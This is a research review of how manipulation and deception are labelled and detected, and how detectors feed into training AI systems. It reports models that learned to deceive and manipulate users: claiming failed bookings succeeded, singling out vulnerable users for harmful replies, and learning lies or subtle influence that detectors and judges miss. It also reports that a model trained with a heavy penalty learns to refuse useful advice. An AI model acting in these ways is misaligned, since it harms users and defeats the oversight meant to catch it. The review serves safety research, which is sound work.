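The experiments did not concern manipulation, but a similar gap seems likely in labels for manipulation. Contro and colleagues define "fear enhancement" as drawing attention to something a person fears about refusing, and intensifying that fear to make her comply. The doctor with the lung cancer statistics does roughly this. A labeller asked whether fear enhancement is present will probably say yes, while one asked whether the doctor wronged his patient may say no. A detector trained on answers to the first question would then flag many good doctors as manipulative.

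For value learning, the judgement about the rule matters more, because it contains the evaluation the AI is supposed to learn. But designers are tempted to ask about features because people can answer some of those questions very consistently, as the narrow questions about companion apps show. One option is to ask both questions about each dialogue, as Contro and colleagues did, and to keep the answers separate. A designer could then see which tactics people tend to condemn and in what circumstances. Balagopalan and co-authors recommend that anyone who releases a dataset state which kind of question the labellers answered.

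### What detectors learn from the labels

Early detectors did badly. On the dialogues where all three students agreed, GPT-4 Turbo, given no examples, was right 66% of the time. Always answering "manipulative" would have been right 69% of the time. The model also labelled 312 of 899 non-manipulative dialogues as manipulative, and Wang and colleagues noticed that it tended to confuse profanity with manipulation. After they trained a smaller model, Llama-2-13B, on the labels, it was right 77% of the time.

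Newer general models gained little on the harder material. GPT-5 Chat scored 71% on the web-video dialogues, barely above the 70% for always answering "manipulative". Gao and colleagues did better by training much smaller models on the labelled dialogues plus extra dialogues and explanations written by a larger model. The table gives their highest reported accuracy on three datasets.

| Material | Dialogues | Highest accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "manipulative" |
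|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 4,000 | 79% | 69% |
| Web videos | 5,000 | 81% | 70% |
| Courtrooms | 1,038 | 91% | 61% |

These scores overstate how well the detectors work, because Gao and colleagues ran the film and web-video tests only on dialogues where all the annotators had agreed. The courtroom dataset also leaves out dialogues without a majority view, and its authors agreed only moderately on tactics, with an alpha of 0.41.

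The high share of manipulative dialogues hides how often a model's flags would be wrong in ordinary use. The model that scored 81% on the web videos caught 83% of the manipulative dialogues and wrongly flagged 23% of the others. If it had the same error rates on 1,000 ordinary conversations, 10 of them manipulative, it would catch about 8 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 230 fair ones, so only about one flag in thirty would be right. An AI that lost reward for every flag would lose it mostly for fair conversations.

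Contro and colleagues have the same worry about their chatbot conversations, even though detection looks much better there. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 96% of the conversations that people had judged manipulative, and 87% of its flags were right. They still consider the model unready to monitor real conversations because it would raise false alarms. Their conversations were also artificial, and in most of them the chatbot had instructions to use a particular tactic, which probably made the manipulation easier to spot.

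Some researchers now use AI to produce the labels as well. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o score 13,000 simulated dialogues for 15 manipulative strategies, while trained human annotators scored 1,680. GPT-4o also played the user in every dialogue. If GPT-4o fails to recognise a kind of manipulation, the simulated user may fall for it and the judge may overlook it. *What People Choose Not to Say* also used labels from a GPT-based pipeline, and had people relabel 100 samples as a check. The annotators reached a kappa of 0.78 with each other, but they worked from the same evidence packets as the pipeline, so the check could not reveal evidence missing from those packets.

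### Reports from the people involved

The people in a conversation know things that a transcript omits. In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov and colleagues (2020) collected some of this knowledge from players of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete to conquer Europe by making and breaking alliances. The sender of each message marked whether they meant it to be truthful, and the receiver marked whether they thought it was. The players labelled 17,289 messages.

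The two marks on each message let a researcher tell whether the receiver suspected a lie or believed it, and whether she trusted an honest message or wrongly doubted it. An outside annotator would have to guess both what the sender intended and what the receiver believed. Peskov and colleagues also trained a model that used the conversation so far and the balance of power between the players to predict lies, and it did so nearly as well as the human players.

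The sender's mark records lies but may miss other ways of misleading people. A player who plans an attack might send only true messages about another part of the board and sincerely mark each one as truthful. The receiver's mark is weaker evidence of dishonesty because it records only her suspicion, and she does not suspect the best lies.

Diplomacy players also have little reason to hide their lies from the researchers, because every player accepts lying as part of the game. The alarm seller would risk his job or a lawsuit if he admitted to inventing burglaries. But because the players accept lying, a lie in Diplomacy may not wrong anybody, and a detector trained on the players' marks would learn to recognise dishonesty in a setting where people consider it fair.

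### Choices that cost something

Researchers can look at what people will give up to avoid treatment they consider unfair, instead of asking them for a judgement. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and a second player accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than about 30% of the sum.

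In the first experiment, 213 people each responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, some from an AI and some from another person. The researchers told 110 of the participants that their responses would train an AI, which they would meet in a later session, and showed them a picture of a webcam as a reminder. This group rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3) than the other participants did. The two groups treated offers of $4 or more alike, and it made no clear difference whether an offer came from a person or an AI.

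Participants might have rejected the extra offers because they expected better ones from an AI they had trained to be fair. A second experiment therefore added people who believed that only others would interact with the AI, and they too gave up money to reject unfair offers.

Rejecting an offer can cost a participant money, which makes a rejection a more convincing label than a ticked box. However, participants received a bonus of only 5% of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 could cost them at most 15 cents. The label also covers only the fairness of the terms, because both players can see the whole offer and neither can deceive the other about it.

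More seriously, people behaved differently once they knew an AI would learn from them. Treiman and colleagues conclude that behaviour during training may not match people's usual preferences. A designer then has two standards of fairness, and watching more rounds cannot show which to use. People might be more principled when setting an example, or they might only be pretending to be. Armstrong and Mindermann described this ambiguity.

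A later study by the same researchers gave reason to doubt that the change was a deliberate performance. It consisted of five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each, and according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), participants kept rejecting unfair offers after the researchers told them the training had stopped. But the researchers had not asked about motives, and Kool said participants may not have been thinking about future consequences. Annotators who know their labels will train an AI might also become stricter than they are in daily life, though these experiments did not test that.

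### Staged interactions

An experimenter who sets up an interaction can decide in advance whether it will be manipulative. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with 233 participants, who faced hypothetical decisions about either money or emotional problems. Each decision had four options. The researchers considered one best and the other three harmful. In the financial scenarios, one harmful option was a product that would make the buyer dependent on it. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI and then rated them again.

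The researchers assigned each participant to one of three AI agents. The neutral agent tried to benefit the user. The manipulative agent had a hidden aim of steering the user towards a harmful option. The third agent had a hidden aim and a set of established psychological tactics for pursuing it. The table shows how often participants switched to a harmful option or to the best one.

| Change after the conversation | Neutral agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
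|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful switches in financial decisions, 35.8% with the neutral agent and 62.3% with the hidden aim, but the gap is large either way. Adding the tactics made almost no difference to how often people switched. The language model apparently found its own ways of persuading people when given only an aim.

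A label taken from an agent's instructions does not depend on anyone's impression of the conversation, but it can still misdescribe what happened in a particular case. Over a quarter of the financial decisions moved towards a harmful option after a conversation with the neutral agent, and some participants moved to the best option after talking to a manipulative agent. The decisions were also hypothetical, so people may have given in more easily than they would with their own money.

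Contro and colleagues told a chatbot to use a manipulative tactic, to be persuasive or to be helpful, so their instructions can be compared with human judgements of the resulting conversations. Annotators saw manipulation in about 84% of the conversations where the chatbot was told to use a manipulative tactic, 75% of those where it was told only to persuade, and 10% of the helpful ones. In the persuasive conversations, the manipulation they saw most often was gaslighting. Labelling the persuasive conversations as fair influence would therefore train a detector to accept conversations that annotators mostly considered manipulative.

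Larger experiments measure both the tactics and their effects. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), from Google DeepMind, involved 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, and covered public policy, finance and health. The researchers measured people's attitudes, then randomly assigned each person to a condition without AI or to an AI under "non-explicit" or "explicit" steering. Afterwards they measured attitudes again and gave participants a choice to act on. Some of these choices had real stakes, which Sabour and colleagues' trial lacked.

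The study scores how often an AI uses manipulative cues (its propensity) separately from how far it changes what people believe and do (its efficacy). An AI might use guilt on everyone and persuade nobody, or it might change many minds with a tactic that is not on the list of cues. With both scores, researchers can check which cues go with which changes. Random assignment also lets them see what similar people do without the AI's influence, which they can't learn from a single transcript.

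### Manipulation that its victims do not notice

Covert manipulation is hardest to label from the victim's own account. In Sabour and colleagues' trial, at least three-quarters of people who talked to a manipulative agent found it helpful. In the financial scenarios, 13.2% mentioned ulterior motives unprompted after talking to an agent with only a hidden aim, and 28.9% did so after talking to one that also had tactics. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 8.1% and 9.7%. A designer who relied on such feedback would have labelled most of the manipulative conversations as fair.

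Of the four sources of labels, staged interactions work best for covert manipulation, because the experimenter knows the hidden aim even when the participant notices nothing. A sender also knows his own aim, so his report is useful if he has no reason to conceal what he did. Outside annotators can come close to knowing the aim when they see an AI's reasoning as well as its words. Rejected offers are of little use, because people reject only what they can see is unfair.

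Staging covers only the kinds of manipulation that somebody has thought to try, and a detector trained on staged examples might learn the habits of an AI following instructions to manipulate. The recommender that turned Finley into a jazz obsessive had no such instructions, and the company may not have known what it was doing. Researchers could still randomly assign some people to use the recommender and others to go without it, then measure how far it changed what people wanted. That would provide evidence of an influence that neither the company nor its users had noticed, but people would still have to judge whether it was fair.

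## From judgements of interactions to human values

Even a perfect detector would only sort interactions into fair and manipulative ones. It could show that the alarm seller deceived his customer, but not whether she wants an alarm. An AI could go from detecting manipulation to learning people's values in at least three ways. It could run a lie detector on what people say about their values, give less weight to choices that followed manipulation, or treat the labels themselves as evidence of how people want their desires to form.

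### Detecting lies about values

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the proof that behaviour alone cannot reveal values, proposed the lie detector in *Using lying to detect human values* in March 2018. He noted that hesitations and grimaces give people away when they claim values they plainly don't have. This strain is odd if no amount of observation can establish what an irrational person values, because nobody could then check the liar's claim.

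He answers that people have a model of their own values and use it to define those values. He suggests that evolution reused this model for interpreting other people. Because the models are broadly similar across people, people tend to agree about each other's values and rationality. A person's own values therefore feel like facts to her, and lying about them triggers the same reactions as lying about an ordinary fact, such as where she was last night.

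Armstrong would therefore train an AI to detect lying and misdirection about facts, then give it a large collection of statements about morals, values and preferences. The statements it classified as sincere would be evidence of what the speakers value. He says this relies on the normative assumption that lying about facts resembles lying about values.

Experiments can test part of that assumption by checking whether a detector trained on factual lies also detects when people misreport their opinions. But experiments cannot show that a person's model of her own values is the right standard for what she values. For example, a lawyer may sincerely describe herself as ambitious but feel relieved every time she misses a promotion.

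A comment on Armstrong's post raises a similar problem. In the commenter's experience, people who claim values they lack mostly believe their own claims. They think of themselves as kind or fond of animals, and do not notice behaviour that makes the opposite obvious to everyone else. A lie detector would pass these claims. Armstrong could reply that if the self-model defines a person's values, the sincere animal lover does value animals and merely fails to act on it. But an AI that accepted this reply would learn people's flattering views of themselves.

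Another comment points out that "I value animals" is nearly worthless as information, while "I value animals more than economic growth" would be more useful. The model that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use shows why. They score each option separately on each value, and then represent a person's overall preference as a weighted sum of the scores:

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …

The weights are all above zero and add up to 1. Suppose one farming policy scores 0.9 for animal welfare and 0.3 for growth, and another scores 0.4 and 0.8. Someone who gives animal welfare a weight of 0.7 rates the first policy at 0.72 and the second at 0.52. Someone who gives it a weight of 0.3 rates them at 0.48 and 0.68. Everyone in this model can sincerely say that they value animals, because nobody gives any value a weight of zero. A sincere preference for the first policy is more informative, since with these scores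 it implies a weight above 0.5 for animal welfare.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore collect two kinds of comparison between options: which one better serves each value, and which one the person prefers overall. They assume that members of a society nearly agree on which option better serves a value but often differ on which they prefer overall. Ordinary statements about values seldom contain such comparisons, so someone would have to ask for them. A lie detector could then help confirm that the answers were sincere.

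### Does lie detection transfer from facts to values?

Nobody seems to have tested Armstrong's proposal in full. Loconte, Russo and colleagues (2023) ran the nearest experiment in *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*. They used three collections of true and false statements: opinions on subjects such as abortion, memories of personal experiences, and plans for the future. They trained a small language model, FLAN-T5, to tell true statements from false ones, then tested it on statements of the same kind or of a kind it had not seen. The table gives the accuracy of the larger of the two versions they tried, where guessing would score about 50%.

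| Tested on | Trained on the same kind | Trained only on the other two kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions | 82.6% | 49.4% |
| Memories | 80.6% | 54.2% |
| Plans | 71.5% | 55.7% |

A model trained to detect lies about memories and plans did no better than chance at detecting lies about opinions. The smaller version did little better, at 53.1%. Part of the reason is that some signs of lying are reversed for opinions. True memories contained more concrete words than invented ones, but false opinions contained more concrete words than true ones. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people giving their real opinion on abortion weigh up abstract considerations, which may be harder to do for a view they don't hold. A detector that had learned to treat concrete words as a sign of truth would then tend to classify false opinions as true.

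Other models fail in a similar way. *UNIDECOR* (Velutharambath and Klinger, 2023) combined 14 English datasets of lies from games, reviews, trials, interviews and statements of opinion. It found no verbal cue that marked lies consistently across the datasets, and models trained on one dataset usually did worse on the others. Models transferred comparatively well between the two opinion datasets.

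These results suggest training the detector on lies about opinions instead. Researchers can collect such lies by asking people to argue for the opposite of what they think. When Loconte and colleagues trained a model on all three kinds of statement together, it scored 82.7% on opinions. This approach avoids assuming that lies about facts resemble lies about values, but it still relies on participants telling the researchers their real opinions.

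Even the high scores may be misleading. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, asked people to argue for a given statement and to report whether they believed it. They counted an argument as deceptive if it contradicted the writer's belief, whether or not the statement was true. In later versions they asked about the belief before and after the writing, because arguing for a claim can change a person's mind. Several kinds of detector that did well on older datasets performed close to chance on this one. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that the earlier successes probably reflected how researchers had collected the data.

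When language models explained their verdicts, they tended to treat both factual correctness and personal opinions as signs of honesty. Neither sign would help a model judge what people say about their values. There is often no fact to check in "I care about future generations", and a model that treats personal opinions as a sign of honesty would judge most such statements to be honest.

Written text leaves out the grimaces and hesitations that Armstrong started from, but brain measurements give his premise some support. Scheuble and Beauducel (2020), in *Cognitive processes during deception about attitudes revisited*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 99 people as they lied or told the truth about religious, political and moral topics and about other likes and dislikes. When people lied, the recordings showed signs of mental conflict and effort that other researchers had reported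 for several other kinds of lie. However, the signs were stronger when people denied liking something than when they pretended to like something they disliked. Armstrong's puzzle concerned people who claim values they lack, which is closer to the second case.

*Neural correlates of deception* (Ofen, Whitfield-Gabrieli and colleagues, 2017) used brain scans to compare lies about past events with lies about personal beliefs. The study confirmed earlier reports that frontal and parietal regions are involved in deception, but in three other regions the activity linked to lying depended on what the lie was about. Ofen and colleagues therefore describe lying about beliefs as partly a separate process.

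Detectors have transferred much better when a language model produced the lies. *Rift* (2026) describes a simple classifier that uses a small model's activations at the end of an answer. After training on lies about geography, the classifier separated lies about science and history from honest answers without error, and every other pairing of the three subjects gave the same result. But all the lies followed one template, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the template. The experiment also did not test statements about values or lies told by people.

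### Discounting choices made under manipulation

Another option is to leave people's statements alone and ask how far to trust their choices. In an example with invented numbers, a phone company offers a customer an upgrade. Before she answers, an AI assigns a probability of 0.5 to her wanting it. In a fair conversation, she says yes with probability 0.9 if she wants the upgrade and 0.1 if she doesn't. In a manipulative one, these probabilities are 0.95 and 0.7, since pressure works mainly on people who would otherwise refuse.

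If the conversation was certainly fair, a yes raises the probability that she wants the upgrade from 0.5 to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90.

Now suppose that the detector puts the probability of manipulation at 0.8. The AI first averages over the two possibilities. If she wants the upgrade, she says yes with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.94. If she doesn't, she says yes with probability 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.58. After a yes, the probability that she wants it is then

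(0.5 × 0.94) / (0.5 × 0.94 + 0.5 × 0.58) ≈ 0.62.

The yes is still evidence that she wants the upgrade, but much weaker evidence than before. A no would remain strong evidence that she doesn't. It would lower the probability that she wants the upgrade to 0.10 in the fair conversation, and to about 0.13 in the suspicious one, because few people who want an upgrade turn it down under a hard sell.

This calculation assumes that manipulation is independent of what she wants, so it uses 0.8 both for customers who want the upgrade and for those who don't. Real sellers may pressure reluctant customers more often. If they manipulated everyone who did not want the upgrade and 60% of those who did, the overall rate would still be 0.8, but the probability after a yes would be 0.57.

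The detector must also make its estimate without seeing her answer. In this example, manipulation makes a yes more likely, so a yes is itself evidence of manipulation. If the 0.8 already accounted for the yes, the AI would need a different formula, which gives about 0.64. The AI could also go wrong by treating repeated choices as independent evidence. Ten yeses to the same manipulative pitch would then push the probability up to about 0.95, although they may only show that the same trick keeps working.

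An error in the detector's estimate can matter much more than any of this. Manipulation is common in the film and web-video datasets. If only 1% of ordinary conversations were manipulative, evidence that justifies an estimate of 0.8 in those datasets would justify only about 0.02 in ordinary conversations. The probability that the customer wants the upgrade would then be 0.89 instead of 0.62.

Someone also has to supply the probabilities of saying yes. If half of customers want the upgrade, the invented figures imply that 50% of all customers accept after a fair conversation and 82.5% after a manipulative one. A staged experiment could measure both percentages. But anti-rational customers, who are more likely to refuse the upgrade if they want it than if they don't, could produce the same percentages, so the designer still has to assume that choices in fair conversations mostly reflect what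 people want.

With that assumption, discounting can help the AI learn about outcomes, such as whether this customer wants this upgrade. But the information comes from her choices, and the detector only adjusts how much each one counts. If all her recorded choices came from manipulative conversations, the AI would discount them all and learn little about what she wants.

### Labels as evidence of meta-preferences

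A label also expresses a preference. When the customer marks the alarm seller's talk as manipulative, she may be reporting that she doesn't want invented burglaries to determine what she buys. This is a meta-preference, a preference about her own preferences. An outside annotator who gives the same label is instead reporting a view about how people in general should be treated.

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) distinguishes several kinds of meta-preference. One person enjoys a film but wishes she didn't. Another dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them in future, because he feels he is missing out. People also care about what changes their preferences, and they generally welcome self-development and object to manipulation. Labels of fair and manipulative interaction bear most directly on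 this last kind.

Ashton and Franklin use these distinctions to criticise existing ways of stopping recommenders from manipulating people. Two of these methods estimate what a user's preferences would have been without the recommender, or with random recommendations, but neither accounts for whether the user welcomes the change. Suppose two people watch the same jazz videos and come to like jazz equally, but only one had hoped to. A method based only on what caused the change must treat them alike.

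Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender able to predict how a video would change someone's preferences could ask for her consent before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers. It could also show users what it has inferred about them. If it has inferred that a user loves 1970s musicals, she could say that this doesn't match her wider preferences, and the system would then treat her viewing as an anomaly. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender might get round these safeguards by changing the meta-preferences themselves. They consider meta-preferences more stable than ordinary preferences, since a nearby burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not her wish to be healthy. They leave open how easy meta-preferences would be to change.

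In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong sketches how an AI could use such information to correct its picture of what a person wants. It would start from the preferences her behaviour reveals and add a correction for bias. Something counts as a bias only if she agrees, at some level, that it is one. Examples include prejudices she would rather not have and decisions she makes out of worry. If the alarm customer does not want to make decisions out of panic, the AI should remove the effect of panic from its estimate of how much she values the alarm. A "manipulative" label could help identify such influences. Her own preferences, rather than the designer's, would then provide a reason to discount her signature.

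People's meta-preferences can conflict, and Armstrong lets the higher-level one win, though he says it is unclear how to weigh them. He gives the example of a diner who orders apple pie, hears that cherry is also available, and switches to blueberry. Most people would not want an option they reject to affect their choice. But someone who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid seeming greedy also lets a rejected option affect her choice, and she would defend doing so. Manipulation has similar exceptions. A smoker may dislike emotional pressure in general but ask a friend to shame him into quitting. An AI that had learned only a rule against emotional pressure would wrongly count his decision to quit as biased.

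When people are asked about their meta-preferences, the choice of questions can influence their answers. Armstrong suggests inferring a person's preferences from data that the AI cannot affect, such as her behaviour over the past year. The AI would then learn what she wanted during that year, which may differ from what she wants now. He also recommends that the AI stay close to the meta-preferences people feel most strongly about.

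One contributor to an online discussion of value learning suggested a more ambitious approach, in which an AI learns correct moral updating from examples. In Dewey's scheme, the AI would learn the rule P(U | h), which turns evidence into beliefs about values, from cases in which people changed their moral views for the better. The contributor suggested this only for toy problems. Real examples would be hard to produce, and the AI would have to search a huge number of possible rules. The contributor also doubted that an AI could start out ignorant and learn how to learn about morality while exploring the world. One difficulty is that it would already need such a rule to know what its experiences showed about morality.

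Labels of fair interaction would supply only part of those examples. They can mark Daniel's weeks of listening to jazz as an acceptable way to change and Elsa's conversion as an unacceptable one. But a correct moral update must also end in a better view, and an honest, patient argument can lead someone to a worse one.

Labels are therefore much more informative about how people want to be treated than about which outcomes they want. Two neighbours might label every sales talk the same way, even though one wants an alarm and the other would rather spend the money on a holiday. An AI that learned from their labels would have good reason to give both accurate burglary figures and time to think. To find out which one wants the alarm, it would have to rely on what they say and choose. Discounting could make it more cautious about those choices, but a lie detector for values has not yet been shown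 to work.

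## Training an AI with a manipulation detector

A detector can also change how an AI treats people. During training, the model writes several replies to the same request, and the detector estimates how likely each one is to be manipulative. A scoring rule combines this estimate with a rating of how helpful the reply was. The training procedure then adjusts the model so that replies like the high-scoring ones become more common and replies like the low-scoring ones rarer. The simplest scoring rule subtracts a penalty from the helpfulness rating:

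reward = helpfulness − w × P(manipulation)

P(manipulation) is the detector's estimate, between 0 and 1, and w is a weight that the designer chooses.

Suppose a customer asks an AI sales assistant whether she needs a burglar alarm. The table gives invented scores for four possible replies. The manipulative replies get higher helpfulness ratings because people often like conversations in which they are manipulated, as most participants in Sabour and colleagues' trial did.

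| Reply | Helpfulness | Detector's estimate | Reward at w = 2 | Reward at w = 5 | Reward at w = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 6 | 0.05 | 5.9 | 5.75 | 4.75 |
| Honest, but the detector suspects it | 6 | 0.3 | 5.4 | 4.5 | −1.5 |
| Manipulative, and the detector recognises it | 9 | 0.9 | 7.2 | 4.5 | −13.5 |
| Manipulative, but the detector misses it | 9 | 0.2 | 8.6 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

At a weight of 2, the manipulative reply that the detector recognises scores higher than the honest one, by 7.2 to 5.9. At a weight of 5, the honest reply scores higher, by 5.75 to 4.5, but the manipulative reply that the detector misses scores highest, at 8.0.

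Any weight above 20 would put the first honest reply ahead of both manipulative ones, but it would also heavily penalize honest replies that the detector wrongly suspects. At a weight of 25, the suspected honest reply scores −1.5, while a refusal to give any advice, with a helpfulness of 1 and an estimate of 0.01, would score 0.75. The model would learn to give no useful advice whenever an honest answer might look suspicious.

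Training a model to score well on a manipulation detector selects for manipulative replies that the detector misses. This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone. If the model happens to give a manipulative reply that the detector scores as fair, the high reward makes similar replies more common in later rounds. A detector that correctly judges 99% of ordinary replies could then misjudge most of the trained model's replies.

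### Learning from users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) examines what a model learns when its only reward is the user's approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and had other language models play the users. Some simulated users wanted support for a harmful urge, such as a return to drugs, or advice on whether to do something risky. Others asked political questions, or wanted to book something without knowing that the booking system was failing. After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained the model towards the highest-rated ones and away from the lowest-rated ones.

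Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The model encouraged users' destructive urges, left out the risks of bad decisions and told customers that failed bookings had succeeded.

A harmful reply could win approval from all of these simulated users. Since many real people would prefer sound advice, Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment on harmful urges with a mixed population in which most users approved only of good advice. The model could read notes about each user's past that hinted at which kind of user it was talking to. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to identify them and give them harmful replies, while behaving well with everyone else. No single way of talking gets the best ratings from both groups, so a model earns the most reward by telling them apart.

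Spot checks can miss manipulation this selective. If a model manipulates 2% of users, a random sample of 100 conversations has about a 13% chance of containing no manipulation. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also missed it, as the model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same on them as it had before the training.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, one of which was to mix ordinary safety training into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. A developer who relied on those tests might wrongly conclude that the remedy had worked.

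The other remedy resembles a manipulation detector. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, judged each conversation, and the researchers removed any it flagged as harmful from the good examples. They tried several versions, including one that graded harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. The judges often reduced the harm, but no version worked best everywhere. In the booking conversations, the judge stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned a subtler way of influencing customers that the judge tended to accept. In the conversations about politics and harmful urges, the judge removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the remaining borderline examples.

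The users were simulated, and the researchers decided how the vulnerable ones would react. They argue that the results matter as long as a small fraction of real people would reward harmful replies. They also expect paid annotators to be harder to target than users, because the model normally knows nothing about the person who will judge its reply. GPT-4o-mini worked from written instructions, so a detector trained on labelled examples might have made fewer mistakes.

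### Lie detectors in preference training

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a trained detector. They studied lies, a narrower category than manipulation but much easier to label. They counted a reply as deceptive only if it directly contradicted facts given earlier in the conversation. Their dataset has about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful reply and a deceptive one. In one example, a company's finance chief asks an AI whether anything has gone wrong with an app that had recommended unsuitable content to children. The truthful reply describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

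The researchers used 5% of the examples to train the detector. It examines the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes a reply, so it can draw on information that the words don't show. They then simulated two labellers for the remaining examples. A cheap labeller usually prefers the lie, perhaps because it sounds better, while an expensive expert sees only the replies that the detector flags and usually rejects the lies among them. The simulation gives an undetected lie a value of 2, a truthful reply 1 and a detected lie −1. The probability that the labels favour the truthful reply is then

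P(truth preferred) = exp(R_truth) / (exp(R_truth) + exp(R_lie)).

By this formula, an undetected lie is preferred to the truth about 73% of the time and a detected lie about 12% of the time. (Cundy and Gleave give 5% for the second figure, but their formula yields 12%.) The detector affects only these labels and is not used directly in the later training. Even so, the most rewarding strategy is to tell lies that the detector misses.

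If the detector catches a fraction t of lies, the average value of a lie is 2(1 − t) − t, or 2 − 3t. This is lower than the value of a truthful reply whenever t is above one-third. Even with a mediocre detector, then, a model that lied without regard to detection would do worse than an honest one. But a model can beat this average by favouring the kinds of lie the detector misses.

Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods. With GRPO, the model learns from scores on its own replies (on-policy training), while with DPO it learns from pairs of replies written in advance (off-policy training). The table shows three of the resulting models, each tested on the same 100 questions. The original model lied in about 22% of its replies on this dataset.

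| Training method | Lies that the detector caught during labelling | Lies among the trained model's replies |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 57% | 93% |
| On-policy | 95% | 8% |
| Off-policy | 82% | 15% |

When the detector missed many lies and the model learned from its own replies (on-policy training), the resulting model lied most of the time and usually avoided detection. According to *Avoiding AI Deception*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, on-policy models lied more than 85% of the time when the detector caught 60–70% of lies. Off-policy models lied about half as often on average, and never more than 65% of the time.

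A detector that catches nearly every lie leaves very few undetected lies in the labelled data, so the reward model trained on those labels cannot learn what they have in common. Cundy and Gleave found some support for this. When they gave a reward model better information about which lies had gone undetected, the detector had to catch about 75% of lies, instead of about 60%, before training produced mostly honest models. A more capable reward model may therefore need a better detector.

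Off-policy training probably helps because the model gets no feedback on its own outputs. It can learn a general tendency from the examples but has little chance to learn which of its own lies would score well.

The third influence on honesty was how close the model had to stay to its starting point. Designers usually subtract a second penalty from the reward, equal to β times a measure of how far the model's replies have drifted from those of a reference model. The effect can be very large. Take the reward formula with a weight of 5, and suppose the reference model gives the manipulative reply that the detector misses once in 1,000 times and the ordinary honest reply otherwise. The manipulative reply scores 2.25 more. In theory, training to the optimum multiplies its odds by

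exp(2.25 / β).

The manipulative reply would still make up less than 1% of replies with β at 1, but about 89% with β at 0.25.

The experiments showed the same tendency. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, a stronger penalty for drifting from the reference model reduced the rate of lying from a peak of 95% to as little as 25%. With a detector that caught about 91%, the penalty made much less difference. Keeping the AI close to the reference model makes sense only if that model is mostly honest, and doing so limits what the AI can learn from the rest of its training.

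Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, off-policy training and a strong penalty for drifting. They also suggest checking the finished model with a detector not used in its training. Their own detector caught about 91% of lies while flagging 1% of truthful replies, but to catch more than 99% of lies it had to flag over 10% of truthful replies. Manipulation detectors are much further from this standard. The best one in Gao and colleagues' tests on web videos missed a larger share of cases and raised far more false alarms. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but using a detector like that for on-policy training would be risky.

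### Larger models and unfamiliar data

Cundy and Gleave trained models with up to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and saw no clear trend with size. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) extended the on-policy experiments to models with up to 405 billion parameters. To compare models fairly, they used a fixed cut-off, counting a lie as undetected if the detector scored it 0.999 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1. They then measured how often each model told undetected lies. When the detector used in labelling caught 99% of lies, this rate fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest.

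The improvement was not inevitable, because larger models might also be better at learning which lies are rewarded. The larger reward models did get better at reproducing the cheap labeller's preference for undetected lies, at least with weaker detectors. However, the larger models were more honest before reinforcement learning began, and this seems to have outweighed the change in the reward models. The trend is less certain for the largest models, because the researchers could afford only a few runs at those sizes. About one reply in seven (14%) from the largest model was still an undetected lie.

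Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a cheaper version without the expert, which gives every flagged reply a value of −1, even if it is true. This is closer to the reward formula, since a false alarm directly penalises an honest reply. It worked about as well as the original. When the detector caught at least 90% of lies, roughly 10–20% of replies were undetected lies under either version. Cundy and Gleave's early trial of the same idea was less encouraging. Lying increased again at the highest detection rates, possibly because of false alarms.

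Unlike the formula, neither version puts the detector's score directly into the reward. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment that did so with a lie detector. The model could learn to evade the detector, but a large enough weight on the detector's score or a strong enough penalty for drifting prevented this. This suggests the formula can work if the designer chooses w and β well, though the right values for manipulation are unknown.

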